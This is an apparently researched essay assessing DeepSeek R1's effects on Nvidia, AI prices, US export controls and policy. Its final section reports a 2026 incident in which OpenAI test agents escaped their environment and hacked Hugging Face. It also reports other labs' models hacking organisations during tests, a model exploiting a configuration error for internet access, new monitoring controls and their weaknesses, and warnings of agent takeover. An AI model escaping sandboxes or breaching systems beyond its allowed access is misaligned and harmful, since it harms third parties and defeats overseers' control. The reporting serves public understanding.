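The Nasdaq 100 recovered within days, but Nvidia took longer. After falling 17%, Nvidia's shares had to rise about 20% to regain their old price, and they didn't pass their 24 January close until June, after a wider crash over tariffs in April. Reinicke, in *Nvidia’s rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*, reports a gain of 58% in the year after the DeepSeek fall, which works out to about 31% above the price before it.

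In November 2026, Nvidia's shares again fell while its sales grew. The shares dropped 9.26% in one day, the sharpest fall since the DeepSeek crash (Sen, 2026, *Nvidia stock crashes 9% in worst fall since DeepSeek shock*). Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*, lists a board investigation into chief executive Jensen Huang, a report that billions of dollars' worth of chips had reached China, and high inflation as causes, rather than a new model. By 10 November the shares were down about 10% for the year, while the Nasdaq Composite was up about 7% (Zaidi, 2026, *Nvidia’s stock selloff*). Huang resigned on 12 November (Mint, *Nvidia Q3 results FY27*). Five days later Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier.

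Nvidia's sales kept growing after January 2025, when investors feared they would fall. Its revenue for the quarter ending in October was $18.1 billion in 2023, $35.1 billion in 2024, $57.0 billion in 2025 and $115.8 billion in 2026. Annual growth slowed from 94% to 62% in the year that included R1's release, but revenue rose by more dollars than the year before, and US export restrictions reduced Nvidia's sales in China. Growth then rose to 103%. Nvidia is also betting on further growth. Its commitments to buy supplies rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

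Nvidia's largest customers responded to the fear within two weeks of the crash. Alphabet announced capital spending of $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the previous year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion in 2025. In January 2026 analysts expected them to spend about $475 billion that year, and by the spring their plans totaled about $725 billion, according to the *Financial Times*.

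Cheaper models can increase total spending on computing, though the pessimists had assumed they would reduce it. Spending is the cost per token times the number of tokens, so when the cost falls by 90%, spending still rises if people use more than ten times as many tokens. Reasoning models make that more likely because they write thousands of tokens before answering. Understanding AI made both points in the week of the crash, so the counterargument didn't depend on hindsight. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later called the crash a "massive overreaction".

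R1 may have slightly raised or lowered spending, since cheap models could have attracted more users while also letting companies do more with each chip. The data can't show which effect was larger, but they show that R1 didn't reduce demand below its prior trend by enough to justify the crash.

### Open-weight models and falling prices

The use of open-weight models has changed much more. Taboga uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of models, to estimate how many trillions of tokens the marketplace's customers used in three separate weeks. The figures for American laboratories count only closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

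| Week beginning | All models | Four US laboratories | Their share | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

Use of the American laboratories' models grew almost forty-fold even as their share fell. That share barely changed in the year after R1, then dropped by 39 points in six months. If R1 had moved developers towards open models, some of the shift should have appeared in 2025. The better Chinese models of 2026 are a more natural explanation. The last week of the data also began four days after K3's release, so some of the traffic may have come from people trying it out.

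OpenRouter isn't representative of all AI use. Borri and colleagues estimate that it handles about 2% of the world's tokens and note that it probably over-represents developers, who can switch models easily. These figures also exclude use through ChatGPT subscriptions.

R1 also only partly explains the changes in AI prices. On 31 January 2025, OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1. OpenAI had announced o3-mini in December, before R1 came out, and planned to release it by the end of January, but competition from R1 may have lowered its price. The best models have stayed expensive. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol cost $30 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost $50.

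### How much R1 caused

Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak, the AI industry has adjusted* argues that R1 "really did change everything", because competitors adopted reasoning models and OpenAI released open weights. The claim about reasoning is weak, since OpenAI had previewed o1 in September 2024, and Alibaba and Google had shown their own reasoning models by the end of that year. R1 did give other developers a published method that worked, and Meta reportedly hurried to add reasoning to its unfinished Llama 4 models. The article also mistakenly gives V3's training cost as the cost of training R1.

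The evidence that R1 led American companies to release open-weight models is mixed. Taboga presents OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron as responses to Chinese competition. But Google had released the first Gemma models eleven months before R1, and Meta had been publishing weights since 2023. OpenAI, which hadn't released the weights of a major language model since 2019, is the best example of a company that changed direction. Eleven days after R1's release, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. R1 probably caused that release, or at least brought it forward.

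Other companies were also close to producing a substitute for R1. Moonshot announced its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1 and published the training method that week, but not the weights. Alibaba had released the weights of an early reasoning model in November 2024 and followed with a much stronger one in March 2025. Alibaba may have hurried because of R1, but it had clearly started work beforehand. Without DeepSeek, developers would probably have had an open model about as good as R1 by the middle of 2025. That model might not have come with a cost figure that frightened investors, or an app that millions of people wanted to try over a weekend.

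## DeepSeek R1, US export controls and the China race

R1 also started an argument about American export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, yet a Chinese company had nearly matched the best American models. Some people concluded that the restrictions had failed, and others that the government should tighten them. Over the next two years the government loosened the restrictions and then tightened them again, mostly for reasons that had little to do with DeepSeek.

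### The rules before R1

Export controls require companies to get a licence before selling certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules for chips. On 7 October 2022 it restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both a threshold for processing power and one for the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. That speed matters because thousands of chips work together to train a large model. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, then the leading AI chip, and its successor, the H100.

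*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 paper by Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS, explains what went wrong. Officials expected Chinese customers to fall back on a chip from 2017 and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new one. But Nvidia's chips contain electrical fuses that let the company switch off faulty parts after manufacture. Nvidia used them to slow the A100's connections to below the threshold without reducing its processing power, and sold the result as the A800. The H800, a similarly limited version of the H100, needed only minor redesign.

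Former officials told CSIS that the government knew by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working as intended. The government banned both chips only in October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the intervening year exceeded $9 billion, although some of that was for chips with little use in AI.

Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It had much less processing power but plenty of fast memory, so it was better suited to running models than to training them. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of fast memory sold separately and of more chip-making equipment, but H20 sales remained legal. BIS also added 140 companies to the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

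On 13 January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced the AI diffusion rule, which would have extended licensing to most of the world, with different limits for different groups of countries. R1 came out a week later, on the day Donald Trump took office. US controls were therefore already tightening before R1, with two big additions in the preceding seven weeks.

### What happened to the controls after R1

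| Step | Was DeepSeek a main reason officials gave? | Under way before R1? | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025: licences required for the H20 | partly | under discussion | tariff dispute with China |
| May 2025: diffusion rule shelved | no | no, but chip firms already opposed the rule | new president, protests from industry and allies |
| July 2025: H20 sales allowed again | no | no | trade talks, Nvidia's lobbying |
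| December 2025: H200 sales allowed | no | no | Trump's talks with Xi, Nvidia's lobbying |
| November 2026: limits on renting chips abroad | no | the House passed a similar bill in 2024 | the Megaspeed scandal |

The H20 restriction is the most likely effect of R1. Nine days after the release, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that Nvidia's chips were powering DeepSeek's model and that this had to end. Members of Congress from both parties also cited DeepSeek when they asked for limits on the H20. But Biden's officials had already discussed such limits. The government imposed them in April and, according to Nvidia, said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. R1 probably strengthened the case for the limits and may have brought the decision forward.

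The restriction lasted three months. In July the government told Nvidia it would grant licences, and Lutnick linked the change to a deal over Chinese exports of rare earths, metals that many industries need. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been using DeepSeek to argue for more sales to China. In May he told investors that China already had AI, as DeepSeek's models showed, and the question was whether it would run on American chips.

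DeepSeek played no visible part in ending the diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and American allies before BIS announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. Nvidia had criticized the rule before R1 came out.

In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) puts the chip about 18 months behind Nvidia's best and reports that the US government would take 25% of the revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that exports couldn't exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the US. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said the sales would strengthen the American "technology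 ecosystem". He also pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

The H200 has more memory and faster connections than the H800, which DeepSeek used for R1 and the US barred from sale to China in 2023. So within a year of R1's release, the government had agreed to let China buy a better chip than the one that caused the alarm. This is very hard to reconcile with the idea that R1 pushed American policy towards tighter controls.

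Beijing then became the main obstacle to sales. By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Chinese companies had held back after guidance from their government (Engadget, *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries only in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November, when about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

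### The position in late 2026

The US government suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of diverting Nvidia's chips to China.

On 16 November, four days after the resignation, BIS issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' rental of chips in other countries, a well-known gap in the controls. Data centres abroad now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is a little over a third of the cluster DeepSeek used to train V3. BIS also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule.

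The new rule resulted from a split within the administration. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

Congress may now make some controls harder for a president to reverse. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips like Nvidia's Blackwell, which is a generation ahead of the H200. The Chip Security Act would require some way of tracking exported chips, and the Match Act would further restrict chip-making equipment. Congress still had to pass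 the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) shows that the Overwatch Act was in the Senate's version of the defence bill by mid-July, so the scandal does not explain all of this. The scandal probably helped by weakening the opposition. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had got a similar measure removed. The Democrats' victory in both houses of Congress in November may also have helped, because it gave Republicans who wanted the bills less time to wait.

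### What DeepSeek's chips can tell us

After R1, people who thought the controls had failed mainly argued that a Chinese company had caught up despite them, and that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to become efficient, so the controls had helped China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Allen replied that DeepSeek had relied on chips it could buy under the earlier, flawed rules, and that the later rules needed time to work. Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that training the most advanced models in 2026 or 2027 would take millions of chips, and that this made the controls more important. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so he had an interest in the outcome, as Huang did on the other side.

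There is fairly good evidence that DeepSeek could have trained V3 and R1 entirely on chips bought legally. The company reports that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for what works out at about 57 days. The largest part of R1's reinforcement learning took 512 of these chips a little over eight days. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, also had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any of the controls, and CSIS says only four other Chinese companies had that many.

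V3's design also suggests that DeepSeek really used H800s. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing communication between chips, which makes most sense if the connections are slow. A company with a large supply of H100s would have had much less reason to do this.

It is less certain what other chips DeepSeek owned. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. It was never legal to sell H100s to China, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to hide them. A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that the company had large numbers of H100s, which Nvidia disputed. If the official was right, the controls were poorly enforced as well as badly designed, but DeepSeek could have built R1 without smuggled chips.

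Allen and Amodei were therefore right about timing in R1's case. The October 2023 rule stopped new sales of H800s but didn't remove those already in China, so a model trained the following year provides little evidence of how well the rule worked. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a 2025 commentary by Huw Roberts, makes the same point and adds that DeepSeek's founder called access to chips his company's biggest challenge.

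The argument about forced efficiency is partly right. The work on communication was a direct response to the H800's slow connections. But the overall saving was roughly what one would expect without any controls. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of three a year. About 28 months passed between the end of GPT-4's training and V3's release, so the trend predicts a saving of:

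3^(28/12) ≈ 13

V3 took about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated computing power to train and was a better model. This fits the trend fairly well, given how rough both estimates are. Allen calls DeepSeek's progress expected and says the only surprise was that it came from China. He also points out that high-speed trading firms like High-Flyer are obsessed with getting the most out of their computers, an obsession DeepSeek would have inherited with or without export controls.

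Efficiency doesn't make chips unnecessary either, because a company with efficient methods and ten times as many chips can train an even better model. In its December 2025 paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's knowledge to having used less computing power than its leading competitors.

Later events gave less support to Allen and Amodei's claim that the controls needed time. By July 2026, nearly three years after the October 2023 rule, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models. Several things might explain this without refuting the claim. China could buy H20s for much of that time, rent chips abroad and smuggle others. In September 2026, American agencies also accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers (ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies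 to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026)). Beijing disputes the charge.

Each excuse is plausible, but together they make the claim hard to test, since any Chinese success can be blamed on another gap in the controls. Amodei's prediction about millions of chips may still be correct. But the controls that governments adopted, with all their gaps, haven't kept Chinese companies far behind.

Critics of the controls now point to Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman, says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. He compares the controls to a 1998 law on satellite exports that he voted for, which encouraged foreign manufacturers to build satellites without American parts.

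The comparison is a reasonable warning, but the figure is weak evidence for it. In those six months Washington was approving H200 sales and Beijing was discouraging them, so China's own policy was the immediate reason Huawei faced so little competition. The earlier controls may well have convinced Beijing that it couldn't rely on American suppliers, but it had been spending heavily on a domestic chip industry since 2014, long before the US restricted AI chips.

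### Sputnik moments before R1

On 26 January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in October 1957. Politicians and commentators had used the phrase many times before. In 2011 President Obama applied it to competition in research and clean energy, and in 2021 General Mark Milley came close to applying it to a Chinese missile test.

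The best-known earlier use of "Sputnik moment" in AI concerns AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the top Chinese player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born investor, argued in *AI Superpowers* (2018) that AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment. The Chinese government published a national AI plan in July 2017, less than two months after Ke Jie's defeat. That was too little time to write such a plan from scratch, and Chinese scientists had been preparing proposals since at least 2016. The match against Lee Sedol may have made officials more willing to consider them.

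China's plan called for some of its AI technology to reach a world-leading level by 2025. A hedge fund had paid for DeepSeek, but R1 looks like a success for the plan because it came out in January 2025. Anyone who had taken the plan seriously should have been less surprised by R1 than most Americans were.

### What followed Sputnik and what followed R1

| | After Sputnik (4 October 1957) | After R1 (20 January 2025) |
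|---|---|---|
| Agencies | ARPA, for military research, in February 1958; NASA in October 1958 | no new agency; the AI Safety Institute got a new name and remit in June 2025 |
| Laws | Space Act in July 1958; National Defense Education Act in September 1958 | a ban on DeepSeek in Pentagon systems in December 2025 |
| Science funding | National Science Foundation's budget rose from $40 million to $134 million in a year | the White House proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half, and Congress largely refused |
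| Education | about $1 billion for loans, fellowships and teaching | no comparable programme |

The White House did exempt AI research from its proposed cuts. The closest thing to a new national programme was the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to build an AI platform for scientific research. The order compared the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but the mission relied largely on existing government laboratories. Private companies increased their AI spending far more than the government did. The largest private project, Stargate, was announced the day after R1's release, so it was already planned before R1 came out.

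Sputnik itself was less of a turning point than people usually say. The United States had announced plans for a satellite in 1955, and it launched one less than four months after Sputnik because the army already had a suitable rocket. NASA took over an aeronautics agency founded in 1915, along with its roughly 8,000 staff. Members of Congress had been trying for years to get federal money for education. The Moon programme came only in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person into space.

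Alarm over Sputnik also grew over several events. A month after the first Sputnik, the Soviet Union launched a much heavier one with a dog on board, and in December an American rocket exploded on live television. After R1, by contrast, DeepSeek's next few updates attracted little attention, and American companies soon released better models.

Even so, Sputnik meets the definition of a turning point much better than R1. Within a year, the US had agencies and laws that it probably wouldn't have had until much later, and most of them lasted. One reason for the difference is that Sputnik's rocket could also carry a nuclear warhead to America, whereas Americans could download and copy R1. RUSI noted that American companies could combine DeepSeek's published methods with far more computing power. Roberts thought a real loss of American leadership might come gradually, if Chinese companies became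 better at using cheap models across the economy.

### Bans, bills and the AI Action Plan

R1's quickest political effect was to prompt restrictions on the use of DeepSeek. Within days, the US Navy told its personnel not to use it. Italy's data protection authority blocked the app on 30 January, and Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices in early February. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) also lists bans by the Commerce Department and by New York, Tennessee and Virginia. These decisions were easy because governments had recently placed similar restrictions on TikTok. Without R1, governments would not have bothered to ban DeepSeek, but they would probably have restricted some other Chinese chatbot once it became popular.

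Congress moved more slowly. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut American AI off from China almost completely, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. A bipartisan bill in February would have banned DeepSeek from government devices. Neither passed on its own, although the defence bill Trump signed that December required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's products.

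Civilian agencies got a general order only on 20 October 2026, 21 months after R1, when the Department of Homeland Security told them to remove DeepSeek's products and any outside tools built on its models. The department had signed the order on 24 July by most accounts, though CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* gives 26 June. The department's main argument is that data typed into DeepSeek's services could reach the Chinese government. That concern makes sense for the app, but an agency that runs the published weights on its own computers doesn't have to send anything to China. The department also says that the models might contain malware or other weaknesses, which is a better reason for including the models in the ban.

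Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, had a wider scope. He had ordered it on 23 January, after R1's release but before the market crash, as part of replacing Biden's AI policy. Some plan would surely have appeared without DeepSeek. R1 may have influenced its recommendations to encourage American open-weight models and to test Chinese models for official propaganda. The plan also called for stronger export controls, including location checks on chips, nine days after Nvidia announced it could sell H20s to China again.

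### The talks with China

By 2026 the wish for stable relations with China had more influence on American policy than alarm about DeepSeek did. In June a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The proposed grounds for listing DeepSeek were that it supported China's military and intelligence services (Morales, 2026, *DeepSeek was set to be added to US Entity List*).

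US diplomacy with China on AI began before R1 was released. The two governments held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026. Axios reported that the US then announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls an AI dialogue. The two governments also extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. At most, R1 helped to persuade Americans that China was close enough to the frontier to be worth talking to.

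China has already used the dialogue to object to American restrictions. When Washington published the order against DeepSeek in October, China's commerce ministry said the order disregarded what the two leaders had agreed and asked the US to make full use of the new mechanism (The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on renting chips abroad took effect. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that they hugged briefly but reached no settlement on chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks officials in Beijing blame the latest restrictions on divisions within Trump's administration and see Trump himself as their best hope of preventing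 more.

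## The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

Eighteen months after R1 raised alarm about a foreign competitor, an American company's own models caused alarm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. The agents left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and five days later OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

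Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI paused training twice and halted the release of a new model. More than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow development, the head of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and the White House and a federal regulator also acted. It's too early to say whether the breach was a turning point, but the order of events shows which of these responses it could have caused.

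### The idea of a warning shot

Many scenarios of advanced AI include a "warning shot", a harmful but limited incident that leads companies or governments to change policy before something worse happens. The breach is the closest real event to this so far. OpenAI called it a warning shot on 26 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*, and a co-founder of Hugging Face called it a "wake-up call".

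The term implies both that an incident revealed a danger and that people then acted on it. In August, only the first could be checked. The term also suits OpenAI because it suggests a lesson for the whole world rather than a failure by one company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, describes the attack as OpenAI's failure, the predictable result of a culture that puts growth above safety.

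The danger wasn't entirely new either. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* finds it surprising that people were so surprised, and points to a May report that attackers had used Anthropic's Claude to break into a Mexican water utility. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that in the weeks before the breach the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were leaving their test environments.

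### OpenAI's two pauses

Sam Altman said in July that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 18 August the company announced it had stopped some kinds of training for two weeks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before.

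By then OpenAI had a second reason to pause. It had rated an unreleased model, Astra, as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its internal policy required it to pause development at that level. It also told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This is consistent with Altman's remark, which was about the pause rather than the safeguards. He made it before 7 August, when OpenAI first said publicly that Astra might be Critical, so the breach better explains when the pause began.

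If OpenAI had followed its own policy, however, Astra would have required a pause within weeks anyway, and the breach affected only the timing. But the policy had never been tested at this level, and a company with a valuable model almost ready has good reasons to interpret such a promise loosely. The breach made that much harder. The pause was also short, with most of the affected training stopped for two weeks. The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, but OpenAI restarted it on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

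The immediate cause of the second pause was a September incident in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Although this incident was much less serious than the July breach, OpenAI reacted more quickly and more broadly than it had to the warning signs before July. This is fairly good evidence that the breach made the company more willing to stop.

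The breach's effect on GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to judge. Walker (2026) reports in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was halting the model's release because the model did poorly in safety tests. Those results could have stopped the release even without the breach, but OpenAI had more to lose from releasing such a model two months after the breach, when state attorneys general were already demanding explanations.

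### What changed in OpenAI's training

The changes OpenAI made during the pauses may matter more than the pauses. Forlini describes a system in which AI models monitor other models during training and tests. It is supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must stop the run. By California's account, the July attack lasted about two and a half days, so a system that worked as planned would have ended it more than two days sooner.

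These controls add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training, so on those parts the same chips do about 83% (1/1.2) of the work they did before. If the increase applied to all training, which it doesn't, OpenAI would lose about 17% of its training work every year. The two-week pause and the 11-day one add up to 25 days, about 7% of a year, although the largest planned run lost more time than that. If OpenAI keeps the controls for several years, they could reduce its training work by more than the pauses did, even though they affect only some parts of training. The extra computing is also an obvious reason to weaken the controls once attention has moved on.

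OpenAI has since barred internet access during frontier training as well. How well the new defences work is uncertain. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

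### Disclosures by other laboratories

At the end of July, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents* reports that the company found these cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and that the earliest dated from April. Meta disclosed a similar case, which it attributed to a mistake by Irregular, the company conducting the test.

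The breach probably led Anthropic to look for the April incidents, or at least to look sooner, since the company had apparently not noticed them for three months. A chart of incidents by disclosure date would therefore show a sharp break in late July, even if there was no such break in when they happened. The jump in the Census Bureau's figures on AI use after it changed its question was misleading for a similar reason.

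Three counts that appeared later cover different things, and none shows whether incidents were becoming more common. Walker mentions tens of thousands of potential incidents that companies and researchers were investigating. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told California it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but stresses that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

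They do make it very likely that some incident of this kind would have become public in 2026 even without the Hugging Face breach. This one was unusual in that the victim detected the attack and disclosed it before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. If Hugging Face had missed it, OpenAI might have found it months later in a routine review and reported it alongside several others.

### The letter, the essay and the accord

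The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories, and the number soon passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political ways to control the pace of AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

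Their main worry was also the automation of AI research, not a security breach. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the letter warns that some companies may be close to automating this research completely, after which capabilities could advance too quickly for people to oversee. A month before the breach became public, Anthropic had called for a verifiable way to pause. The letter would therefore probably have appeared that summer even without the breach, though with fewer signatures and less attention. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* shows how receptive some readers already were. The day before the letter came out, it argued that a slowdown takes so long to coordinate that work on one had to start immediately.

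The industry remained divided after the breach. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the letter, Mark Zuckerberg criticised rival laboratories for talking too much about doom. A few days earlier, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had backed a different letter, which presented open-weight models as the way to make AI safe.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, arguing that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Without a slowdown, he warned, AI could be capable within six to twelve months of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). His general concern predated the breach: in June he had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions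 move far too slowly for AI. But the swarm closely resembles what had just happened at OpenAI on a smaller scale, so the breach probably shaped his argument and made people more willing to listen.

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits. Walker notes that its rules resemble what the companies were already doing. Because the accord requires so little, the breach can't explain much change in how the companies behave, though it may explain why they and the president wanted a public ceremony that month.

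### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, confirmed on 30 September, the day after the accord, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Despite that timing, the inquiry may not have been a response to the summer's incidents, because Walker reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. The Associated Press relays a report that it had been under way for months, and CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) says the agency opened it that summer. If all three are right, it began between June and 21 July.

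Even if the inquiry began before 21 July, the breach could have caused it, because Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July. However, Mint reports that a senior FTC official told Reuters that the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was already concerned about AI companies and that the breach made the matter more urgent. Regulators may want to appear farsighted, so this account deserves a little caution, but it is the best evidence available. It suggests that the breach sped up an inquiry that would have happened anyway.

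Ferguson also disagrees with the companies about the danger. He has accused them of trying to scare the public into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors, and he rejects the idea that agents "break loose" without anyone being responsible.

The states' actions are much easier to attribute to the breach. In August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI about it, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). California subpoenaed the company in October and sued it on 16 November. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. California would not have brought such a case in 2026 without the breach,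 although at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users.

The fines would matter far less to OpenAI than a court order about how it may train and test its models. California is asking for up to $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe up to $200,000, while investors value OpenAI at more than a trillion dollars. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. OpenAI says California is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

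### Which measures are binding

| Measure | Can anyone enforce it? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses | no | both lifted by 1 October |
| OpenAI's new training controls | no | in use |
| Halt to GPT-6.1 Astra's release | no | announced 28 September |
| White House accord | no | signed 29 September |
| FTC inquiry | yes, the agency can demand documents and testimony | demands in preparation when it was confirmed |
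| California's lawsuit | yes, if the state wins | no ruling yet |

Both enforceable measures rely on consumer-protection law that long predates the breach. As with ChatGPT, governments acted fastest where they already had a suitable power. The strictest federal measure of the summer came before the breach. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its models for national security reasons, and it lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, according to Fakti's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models says its a wake-up call*.

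### One shock or a run of incidents

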